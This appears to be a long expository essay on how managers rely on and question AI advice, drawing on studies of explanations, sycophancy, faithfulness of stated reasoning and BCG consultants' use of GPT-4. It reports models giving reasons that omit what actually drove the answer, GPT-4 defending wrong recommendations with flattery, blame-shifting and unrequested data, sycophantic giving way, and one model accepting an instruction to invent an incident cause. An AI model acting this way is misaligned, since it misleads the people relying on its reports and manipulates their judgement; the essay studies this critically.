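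Mishra and colleagues tried a seemingly more informative approach, showing people how an AI had reached its overall view. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, assessed each car from its photographs, its specifications, and both together. Everyone saw the overall assessment. Some also saw the two separate assessments, some written explanations, and some both. Participants received no feedback.

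| | Overall assessment only | With separate assessments and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fuller display made more correct decisions because they followed the AI more often, and the AI was right 75% of the time. They did not get better at telling when it was wrong. Anyone who accepted every assessment would have been more accurate than any of the groups. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same display could have lowered their accuracy.

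Seeing the separate assessments changed people's decisions only when the assessments agreed. For those cars, people who saw them rejected 25.0% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who did not. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and could share the same mistakes. The researchers had in fact chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not. In a deployed system, conflicting assessments might well predict errors, but users would need feedback or an explicit warning to discover that.

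This result fits the verification theory well. The explanations described how the AI had read the listing, which participants already had, and added nothing that participants could use to determine whether the price was fair.

Written explanations helped far more when people solved logic problems. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions from the US law-school admission test, and ChatGPT-5 answered 60% of them correctly. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, more than the AI alone. Students who saw explanations followed right answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%) and more often replaced wrong answers with right ones (47.5% against 27.5%). On visual puzzles like those in their first study, the same researchers found no significant difference in accuracy among 80 students who saw the AI's answer alone or with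 an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities.

A logic question contains everything the reader needs to check an argument, and both the question and the explanation are in words. To check a verbal description of a grid of shapes, the reader first has to turn it back into a picture. Showing the AI's probabilities did not help the logic students (47.0%), probably because the AI often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers.

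Still, the verification theory did not predict this result. Based on the study by Bansal and colleagues, Fok and Weld had listed written reasons for law-school questions among the explanations that do not let people verify an answer. Cohen and colleagues reused that study's expert-written explanations, and students who saw them got only 55.5% right. If experts' reasons helped much less than ChatGPT-5's on the same questions, readers' ability to verify an answer may depend heavily on how clearly the argument is written out. Each group had 20 students, so the gap needs confirming.

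### Are a language model's stated reasons the real ones?

Barez and colleagues warn that a language model's stated reasons can differ from the real ones. They argue that each step in a faithful account has to make a causal difference to the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant. The conclusion also has to depend on the steps as a whole.

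Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt. At the bank, the hint might be a branch manager's note in the loan file saying he would decline the loan. An analyst runs the file through the model with and without the note. If the recommendation changes to "decline" only when the note is included, but the model's page of reasons lists only margins and cash reserves, the page omits the note that changed the recommendation.

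Omissions like this are common. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When these models relied on a hint, they disclosed it less than 20% of the time. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning models describe their reasoning more faithfully than other language models do. The 20% figure comes from models that are more than a year old, and it concerns hints, which a model can use without any reasoning.

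*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap, arguing that a model may write its reasoning after or alongside the computation that produces the answer, and that training rewards reasons people find acceptable. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer, but its reasoning tends to be faithful when it needs the written steps to get the answer right. The steps a model writes out for a complicated cash-flow projection are therefore probably a better record of what it did than the four reasons it gives for an easy "decline".

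Some explanations that fail these tests may be incomplete rather than false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that a model may leave out an influential cue because its computing budget limits how much it can write. In either case, the credit officer does not learn about the branch manager's note.

Decision-makers cannot assume that an answer is right because the model's explanation faithfully describes its reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared faithfulness with correctness across several models and sets of questions and found no consistent relationship. A model can accurately report mistaken reasoning, or reach a sound conclusion and justify it with reasons it did not use.

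Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. If the model's page points to a real gap in the accounts, the officer can confirm the gap and use it, even if something else produced the recommendation. Faithfulness matters more over many decisions. The bank needs to know what drives the recommendations to predict how the model will treat the next applicant, or to find out whether it penalises certain districts. *Position* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which researchers change the factor given as decisive and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. If the page gives low cash reserves as the reason for declining, and the model still recommends declining when the analyst triples them, the bank has evidence that the stated reason was not decisive, which it could not have got from reading the page. The paper also proposes training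 models to pass such tests.

### Reasons for transparency besides accuracy

A decision-maker may need reasons even if they do not make her more accurate, because she has to answer for the decision. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, discuss a doctor who favours one treatment while a highly accurate AI recommends another without giving reasons. If she follows her own view, she knowingly makes the choice that is more likely to be wrong. If she defers, she abandons her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, and can tell the patient little more than that the AI recommended the treatment. Lim and colleagues accept that this explanation might sometimes be adequate, but it leaves out why the treatment is better than the alternatives.

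If the AI gives reasons for its recommendation, the doctor can assess them and decide whether to change her mind, which they call critical engagement. In one of their examples, the AI's recommendation depends partly on a patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into this and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. An opaque AI could have led her to the same treatment, but she would have learned nothing she could apply to her next patient. If she finds instead that the AI has made a false association, she has a reason to reject its advice.

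People who are given no reasons for an AI output may invent their own. In a series of experiments, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, found that when people's own approach to a problem unexpectedly failed, they became more likely to accept an opaque AI suggestion blindly. They also put effort into explaining the suggestion, and some became so absorbed in working out why the AI might be right that they neglected other clues in the task. A credit officer who did this could write a convincing justification for the file and believe it, although it had nothing to do with the score.

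Lim and colleagues are wary of having a language model write justifications for another system's outputs. They compare it to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. The rhetorician could defend bad decisions as well as good ones, so the defence is no evidence that a decision was good. They therefore count an AI as transparent only if a person can understand it directly or if a second model closely reproduces how it works. They leave open whether that is feasible for the most capable systems.

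An AI's reasons can also be accurate but useless to the person deciding. Lim and colleagues discuss a case in which an AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because the patient likes badminton. The patient and his doctor can do little with that reason, but its oddness can prompt a developer to look for a fault in the training data.

Lim and colleagues confine their argument to medicine and accept that greater accuracy could sometimes justify an opaque system. They expect transparency to improve patients' outcomes, and do not concede that it leaves accuracy unchanged. They expect this partly because seeing the reasons for an output should discourage people from accepting it uncritically, for which they cite the maze studies. This is the weakest part of their case, because the highlighted routes reduced over-reliance only on the hardest mazes, and people in the used-car experiment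 rejected less of the AI's wrong advice when they saw the fuller display.

Explanations can support accountability even without such gains. A bank that records the main reasons for every score can tell a business owner what counted against her, and an auditor can examine the reasons for thousands of scores together. Suppose the auditor finds that the applicant's district was the deciding factor in 400 of last year's rejections. The credit officer could not have discovered this from the explanation in any single file, but the bank can now investigate whether district predicts default well enough to justify its weight in the score.

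## What happens when a manager challenges a language model?

A credit officer can argue with a chat assistant in a way she cannot with a score of 0.31. If the assistant recommends declining a grocer's loan because the business has thin margins, she can ask where the figure came from, point out that every grocer has thin margins, or say that she disagrees. The assistant answers within seconds, usually in a reasonable tone.

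A manager who challenges a model's recommendation wants to find out whether it was right. She can learn this from the model's response only if it responds differently when its first answer was wrong than when it was right. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of such questions, and she answers every recommendation with "I'm not convinced. Are you sure?"

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
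| Keeps its answer when it was right | 95% | 70% |
| Keeps its answer when it was wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that the first answer was right, if the model keeps it | 95% | 82% |
| Chance that the first answer was right, if the model drops it | 20% | 75% |

Questioning Model A is worthwhile, but the manager learns almost nothing by questioning Model B. Before she questions it, a recommendation from Model B has an 80% chance of being right. That chance rises to 82% if the model keeps its answer and falls to 75% if the model abandons the recommendation. If she rejects every recommendation that Model B abandons, she rejects three right ones for each wrong one.

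When challenged, Model B defends wrong answers. It also changes right answers to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Asking for its reasons does not solve either problem, because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

If the officer's objection contains new information, such as a large contract signed last week, the model should reconsider. Because its new answer takes the contract into account, it does not show whether the first answer was sound given the original file.

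### Consultants who tried to check GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Warwick, examines the first fault. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The employees had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged every exchange, including 4,339 prompts, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

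The consultants challenged GPT-4 by asking it to clarify or justify its suggestions, checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies and proposing alternatives. GPT-4 tended to keep its recommendation, and its first response was usually more statistics and other material to support it. When a consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency. If the questions continued, the replies included a still wider range of arguments and appeals.

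Randazzo and colleagues group the tactics under Aristotle's three means of persuasion. GPT-4's appeals to credibility included laying out its calculations, apologising for errors while treating them as minor, and shifting the blame, as when it said a consultant had not provided any financial data. Its appeals to logic included comparisons and precise-looking figures that favoured its existing analysis. Its appeals to emotion included echoing the consultant's wording, writing about what "we" could achieve, and agreeing with objections ("You are correct in your assessment"). MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the research for managers, adds that GPT-4 produced a lot of data and analysis that nobody had requested.

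Some of these GPT-4 replies resemble sycophancy because they express agreement with the person, but they keep the original conclusion. A manager who reads that she is correct may think she has won the argument and not notice that the recommendation hasn't changed.

An article in Fortune (2026) by people who ran this experiment describes 244 consultants using GPT-4 on a business problem, with nearly 5,000 interactions. Harvard D^3, a research institute, lists Randazzo as the first author of the related paper on different styles of working with AI. Most likely, 244 people used GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its output. The total of 4,339 prompts fits this reading, since it would be about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72. If so, roughly 70% of the consultants made no attempt at validation that the researchers counted, and the findings about persuasion describe the more careful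 minority.

### Persuasion, or a fair defence of an answer?

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that the study used a 2023 model and that its business case may have no correct answer. He adds that he too might defend his approach against a professor's judgement if he were a business student, especially if the professor resorted to rhetoric such as calling his answer "persuasion bombing".

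The case seems to have had a correct answer. BCG describes what appears to be the same task as having a "right" answer. Ethan Mollick, who worked on the original experiment, explains in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the designers looked for a problem on which the AI would be wrong but convincing. Consultants solved it 84% of the time without AI and 60–70% of the time with it.

The study used a problem selected to defeat GPT-4, so most of the answers the model defended were bound to be wrong. If it had been right, the same persistence would have protected consultants from talking themselves into an error. The study gives good reason to think that GPT-4 often kept its answer when it was wrong. To judge how informative that persistence was, readers would also need to know how often it kept a right answer under the same pressure. The study covers only one case at one firm.

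Downes's point about the student is harder to answer, because a good analyst also defends a conclusion with evidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deception. Many of GPT-4's replies fall between the two. A consultant can check one sales figure, but she can't check thirty with an hour left. Praise for her sharp questions may sound sincere and even be deserved, but it is irrelevant to which brand should get the money.

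Newer models may be wrong less often than GPT-4, but they are also very good at arguing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and practised for hours. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and human-length messages. An assistant that responds to a manager with a large number of statistics has the same advantage over her.

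A language model's persuasiveness is not a reliable sign that its claims are true. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The model could move people towards the theory as well as away from it.

The AI in these experiments had been instructed to persuade people, which is not how a bank would set up an assistant for loan files. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not translated into persuasion outside them. This is more reassuring about election campaigns than about offices, because a campaign has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, while a manager questioning an assistant has already started the conversation and wants its advice.

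### Giving way to the user

The opposite fault has a fairly well understood cause. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that models often agree with a false statement if the user suggests she wants that answer. Some also make up justifications for the user's conclusion. For the credit officer, that could mean a page of plausible reasons to approve a loan she had already said she liked.

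A proper test challenges the model both when it is right and when it is wrong. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested models this way on exam and safety questions, using several turns of argument that pushed sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes away from it. After sustained misleading arguments, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered only about 27% of the exam questions correctly. The researchers also found a trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. They proposed training models on both kinds of challenge, because a model that learns only to resist will also resist correction.

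A manager can trigger sycophancy without disagreeing with anything, by building a mistake into her question. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested this with business scenarios into which they had inserted a flawed instruction. One defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in its first month. Another required a firm to convert half of its bottle customers to tubes while bottle sales stayed at 100%. The third told the model to invent a plausible cause for an incident because a customer wanted the report in 7 days instead of 30. The responses were as follows:

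| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absurdly low target | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Impossible sales target | Noted the flaw but tried to comply | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Invented cause | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The models resisted the dishonest instruction most, but a manager is unlikely to give one by accident. Three of the four models accepted the low target, a mistake that could easily get into a real brief. The test used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, giving twelve verdicts in all. It shows that capable models from 2025 could accept a bad premise, but it is far too small to rank them. Their developers have since released newer models.

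Most of the study concerns instructions that are vague rather than false, such as a demand for a "highly effective" plan. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, ten each for strategic, tactical and operational decisions. Every scenario contained three of four types of ambiguity, and each model had to name exactly three. Gemini identified 95.6% of the ambiguities, Claude 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 83.3%. A model that picked three of the four types at random would average 75%, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

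Three management academics then answered the clarifying questions that Gemini had produced. Gemini gave advice on each scenario in its original form, with two ambiguities resolved, and with all three resolved. Claude rated the advice from 1 to 5. Its average rating for how well the advice respected the manager's constraints rose from 3.15 with no ambiguities resolved to 4.53 with all three resolved. Its ratings for how readily a manager could act on the advice hardly changed, so the credit officer cannot tell from a clear list of next steps whether the assistant had to guess what she meant.

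### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that cover these situations. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the question is phrased. A model may acknowledge why a user holds a view, but should not change its own position merely to agree with the user. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give its honest opinion rather than tell people what they want to hear, and be open about how confident it is. It must not influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning, and may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Under such a rule, GPT-4 could have used figures, but not flattery, to defend its choice of brand.

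Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. That August the company reported that GPT-5 had reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models were much less sycophantic than an earlier one. But when they had to continue conversations in which an older Claude model had already gone along with the user too readily, they corrected course in only 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Anthropic's tests were mainly about users' wellbeing, and the results for 2025 models may not hold for current ones.

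A bank also needs to know how often the model corrects itself when the user is right, because a developer could achieve a low rate of sycophantic replies with a model that never backs down.

### Fashionable advice

A model can give poor advice even if it neither defends that advice too strongly nor backs down when challenged. Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two courses of action in workplace dilemmas, such as whether a company should favour long-term or short-term growth, or use technology to automate jobs or to augment them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that across 15,000 simulations the models usually clustered around the same option. In many cases they kept a strong preference when the researchers reworded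 the question or asked for pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one.

The researchers attribute this to models absorbing the connotations of words from their training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. They call the result "trendslop".

A manager cannot tell from a single answer whether the reasons an assistant gives affected its advice. Suppose she asks whether her warehouse should automate packing or buy tools that help the packers. The assistant recommends the tools, citing her experienced staff and unpredictable orders. Both facts are true and relevant. To discover that they made no difference to the recommendation, she would have to see the assistant give the same advice to a warehouse with inexperienced staff and steady orders. If she asked it why, it would only give more reasons of the same kind.

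The advice may have been good despite the clustering, because if long-term investment suits most companies, a good adviser will recommend it to most of them. But the models' preference often seemed to come from the names of the options, which should worry a manager who wants advice about her own situation.

### Testing an answer

The BCG researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. An officer who doubts a margin can check it against the accounts. If she asks the model to confirm the figure, it may apologise and repeat the same error. The advice is based on what went wrong in the consultants' conversations and on the fact that an independent record can show that the model is wrong. Outside checks work for margins and citations but less well for a judgement such as which brand to invest in, because she can verify the inputs but not the conclusion.

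The work by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that she should also limit how much the model can write in reply. She could ask for its single strongest reason, in two sentences, with the page of the accounts that supports it. This is an inference from an experiment in which the AI lost its advantage when it had to write at human length and speed, and that experiment did not involve checking loan files.

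To test for sycophancy, the manager can ask the question again without revealing her own view, in a new conversation so that the earlier argument does not affect the reply. For a stricter test, she can ask it in two new conversations, saying that she is inclined to approve the loan in one and to decline it in the other, and changing nothing else. If the recommendation follows her inclination each time, it is of very little use. Evidence that models lean towards a user's stated view strongly supports this test. But a recommendation that passes may still reflect a preference for fashionable answers, which the Esade results show can persist when a question is reworded.

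To detect such a preference, the manager has to change the facts, as in the test of a model's stated reasons, and see whether the advice changes when it should. She should also find out what the model had to assume. The clarification experiment directly supports asking the model to list unclear points before it answers and then settling them, although another model did the scoring.

Walsh reports that the BCG researchers also recommend that firms run "judge agents", separate models that criticise the first model's output. Some evidence suggests that a model can do this usefully. Ozturk Birim and colleagues had 16 practising managers rate ten of the pieces of advice that Claude had rated. Claude's ratings rose and fell broadly in line with the managers' average (a rank correlation of 0.715), but were harsher, averaging 3.53 against the managers' 4.58. The researchers point out that individual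 managers agreed with one another far less, with an average correlation of 0.158. That comparison makes Claude's agreement look stronger than it is, because the average of 16 people's ratings is much steadier than any one person's. Claude's agreement with the managers also does not prove that either was right.

A second model is least useful for catching mistakes it shares with the first. All seven models in the Esade study leaned towards similar strategies, so a model from another company might well approve the same fashionable plan. A model told to find fault will also probably find some in good advice. To guard against this, the officer can give the second model the case for approving and the case for declining, without saying which came from the first model, and ask for the weakest point in each. She should then check those points in the accounts, as she would any other claim.

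A bank could also measure how its own assistant responds to a challenge. It would ask the assistant a few hundred questions with known answers, such as whether a set of accounts breaches a loan condition, and object to every answer in the same words, whether the answer was right or wrong. Counting how often the assistant keeps its right answers and how often it keeps its wrong ones would show whether it is closer to Model A or Model B. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

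## What makes a manager able to question an AI output?

A credit officer who wants to test a recommendation against a business's accounts has to know what healthy accounts look like. She also needs the accounts themselves, enough time to read them, and a bank that will let her act on what she finds. She corrects a wrong output only if she suspects it, confirms the error and gets the decision changed. If the chances of these are s, c and a, each assuming that the step before succeeded, she corrects a share

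s · c · a

of the wrong outputs. Her knowledge of lending, her knowledge of the tool's errors and her sense of her own competence mainly affect s. Time and independent evidence affect c, and authority and supportive colleagues affect a. The figures below are invented, but they show how a single missing condition can cancel the others.

| | Suspects the error | Confirms it | Gets the decision changed | Wrong outputs corrected |
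| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% |
| After training | 90% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| After training, with no time to check | 90% | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| After training, with no authority | 90% | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The conditions also affect one another. An officer whose objections never change anything will probably stop looking for errors, so a low value of *a* eventually lowers *s*.

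### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

Subject knowledge helps people notice that an output is odd, but it can also make them too ready to reject good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave answers without reasons, the tutors were wrong on 20.6% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 13.4% for the lay participants. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure when they worked without AI, so the tutors had probably rejected more good advice. The groups also did not differ significantly when the AI gave written reasons. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters likewise gained less than novices from a nearly perfect AI.

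An expert therefore also needs to know where the tool tends to fail. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people who use language models often don't know how the outputs could be flawed, and that benchmark scores may mean little to them. A credit officer who reads that a model scored 85% on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, still doesn't know how well it assesses seasonal businesses.

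Doctors made better use of a language model when they could see which of its recommendations were doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. One group of physicians, the control, saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average judgement of three models from different families. This second group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

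The same physicians saw both kinds of information, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The rating for each case is the more likely cause, since an overall accuracy figure did little to help people in Behzad and colleagues' income experiment. The design also favoured the traffic light, because other models can often spot an error a researcher inserted but might well give a green light to a mistake they would make themselves.

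### Knowing when one is likely to be wrong

An officer who knows how often the AI is right also needs to know how often she is right herself. Suppose the AI is right on 85% of a certain kind of file and she is right on 70%. If she believes she is right on 90%, she will keep overruling it.

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people's confidence in their own judgement affected their decisions more than the AI's stated accuracy did. They had 121 people read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants marked their prediction and confidence on a single slider, saw a prediction from an AI randomly described as 51% or 80% accurate, and then decided again. When participants were confident in a prediction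 and the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer only 29.8% of the time, even when told it was 80% accurate. When they were unsure, they switched 39.8% of the time, even when told it was 51% accurate.

The paper says that adjusting people's self-confidence could improve the performance of person and AI together by nearly 50%. But the researchers did not adjust anyone's confidence. They compared decisions that people had made with more or less confidence, and the figure of nearly 50% is a relative change in how often people accepted the AI's advice, not in how often they were right. These are the acceptance rates when the person and the AI disagreed:

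| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More confident decisions | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Less confident decisions | 41.2% | 43.2% |

The projected gain comes from making people less confident whenever the AI is right, which raises their acceptance of its advice from 27.9% to 41.2%, and more confident whenever it is wrong, which lowers acceptance from 43.2% to 20.9%. A system that could do this would have to identify which of the AI's answers were wrong, so it could correct them instead. Lowering everyone's confidence would make people accept more bad advice along with the good. Unsure participants accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice, so doubt made them more likely to accept advice but no better at judging it.

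In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an exercise to bring people's self-confidence closer to how often they were right. This improved people's reliance on the AI in some respects but not others, and did not significantly improve their final accuracy. The researchers suggest that the exercise may also have improved people's first answers, which would leave less room for the AI to improve on them.

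When an AI displays its confidence, people's confidence in their own judgement can shift towards it, as participants' did in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). Whether this helps depends on how each person's initial confidence compares with their accuracy. If an officer is right 70% of the time but feels 90% sure, an AI that displays 75% confidence may bring hers closer to her actual accuracy, while one that displays 98% will make her more overconfident.

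People may not be able to tell afterwards whether the AI helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy had not changed did. They seem to have known that the AI changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better.

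### What does AI literacy training achieve?

Employers often hope that teaching people how AI works and fails will lead them to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

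Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average that includes the three cases with sound recommendations. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. These physicians had medical knowledge, AI training, other sources to consult and more than twelve minutes a case, yet the errors still misled many of them. The training did not prevent the damage, and whether it reduced it is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

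A much shorter course did change how teenagers used a language model. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned why fluent answers can be wrong, and practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they and a group who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

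Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others, while the two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the answers more accurately and did modestly better on the problems. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, and 27 pupils who had attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop also did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is much of what a manager has to do.

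Questionnaires about pupils' views of AI and awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved or how well they did. An employer who judges a course by asking staff whether they now understand AI could therefore approve one that changes nothing. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) reports a survey with a similar limitation. Students who relied more on language models thought their writing was more original, and this link was stronger among those with higher AI literacy, but the survey did not measure whether the writing was more original. Students who depended on the models also tended to feel more capable, but this link was weaker among those with higher AI literacy, so literacy did not simply inflate confidence. Both effects were very small.

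The workshop pupils practised on actual answers. Someone who has only read that "AI makes mistakes" may still not recognise one. Katherine Kellogg of MIT, interviewed by Walsh in *3 ways to use AI*, recommends letting new employees experiment with AI, with feedback on the results, so that they learn where it works for them. Her advice is consistent with the evidence on outcome feedback, but neither the workshop nor the physicians' trial tested it.

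### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

People with the same tool and the same task can differ greatly in how much of the thinking they do themselves. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three styles of working with GPT-4 among the 244 BCG consultants who used it to recommend a brand for investment. The researchers scored each consultant's memo to the chief executive on whether it named the right brand and how persuasive it was.

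| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Use of GPT-4 | Back-and-forth throughout the task | Selected subtasks only | The whole task, with little discussion |
| Accuracy | Lower than centaurs | Highest | Lower than centaurs |
| Persuasiveness | High | High | Lower |
| Skills developed | Working with AI | Business knowledge and analysis | Neither |

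*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, groups professionals who used GPT-4 into centaurs, self-automators and cyborgs. One centaur asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into a single prompt, and 44% of them used the output unchanged. Cyborgs questioned GPT-4 much more, but they were sometimes convinced by a wrong answer when it defended it.

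Centaurs' accuracy does not prove that their style is best. The consultants chose how to work, and those who already knew how to solve the problem may have needed less help. The study also used a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, which favoured anyone who did the main analysis alone. On a task that the model handles well, self-automators might have been just as accurate and much faster. The findings on skills come from one task, so they mainly describe what people practised rather than any lasting change in ability.

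The styles are also hard to detect from a finished document. Candelon and colleagues point out that acceptance rates can look the same for a self-automator who accepts the first draft and a cyborg who accepts a draft after long revision. The share of self-automators may be higher in ordinary offices, because the consultants in the study were highly motivated and knew researchers were studying them.

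### Time, evidence and the cost of a procedure

At Urbanside, the chest and breast radiologists both had the evidence to question their tools, but only the chest radiologists had the time. The Pakistani trial's MedPath registration lists time constraints, fatigue and incentives for efficiency among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the researchers did not vary any of them.

An employer might try to ensure careful work by prescribing how people use AI. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested one such procedure with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, and everyone in the experiment could use its Copilot assistant. The researchers randomly assigned the employees, in 194 pairs, to one of two groups, and both groups did two tasks.

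For the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Pairs in the protocol group had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The other pairs worked however they liked. For the second task, each person responded in writing to concerns about privacy, job losses and AI's energy use. Before this task, the protocol group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", giving it context and feedback as they might a smart intern. The comparison group had standard training in Copilot's features. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the documents.

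| | Comparison group | Protocol and "thought partner" group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs who produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score for the plan, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| People who produced a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score for the response, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Responses with full marks | 61.8% | 77.0% |

The protocol group's plans were clearly worse. Part of the gap arose because the grader favoured longer plans, and the comparison group averaged 740 words while the protocol group averaged 454. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. The protocol group also worked in the afternoon and the comparison group in the morning, but tiredness alone could explain the result only if it were about three times as harmful as earlier research suggests. Many people in the protocol group could not follow the procedure. Of the 165 whose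 answers showed what had happened, 77 could not meet their partner and only 37 used Copilot together as instructed.

The "thought partner" training did not significantly raise the average score for the second task (p = 0.22). The difference in full marks was significant, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing that 68% of all responses had the maximum score. That difference could also reflect who stayed to finish, since more than half of the protocol group handed in nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the first task, how helpful they found Copilot, or how likely they were to use it again. The protocol group became keener to explore AI during the second task, but they had begun it with lower opinions after the frustrating first task, so the increase may only have been a recovery.

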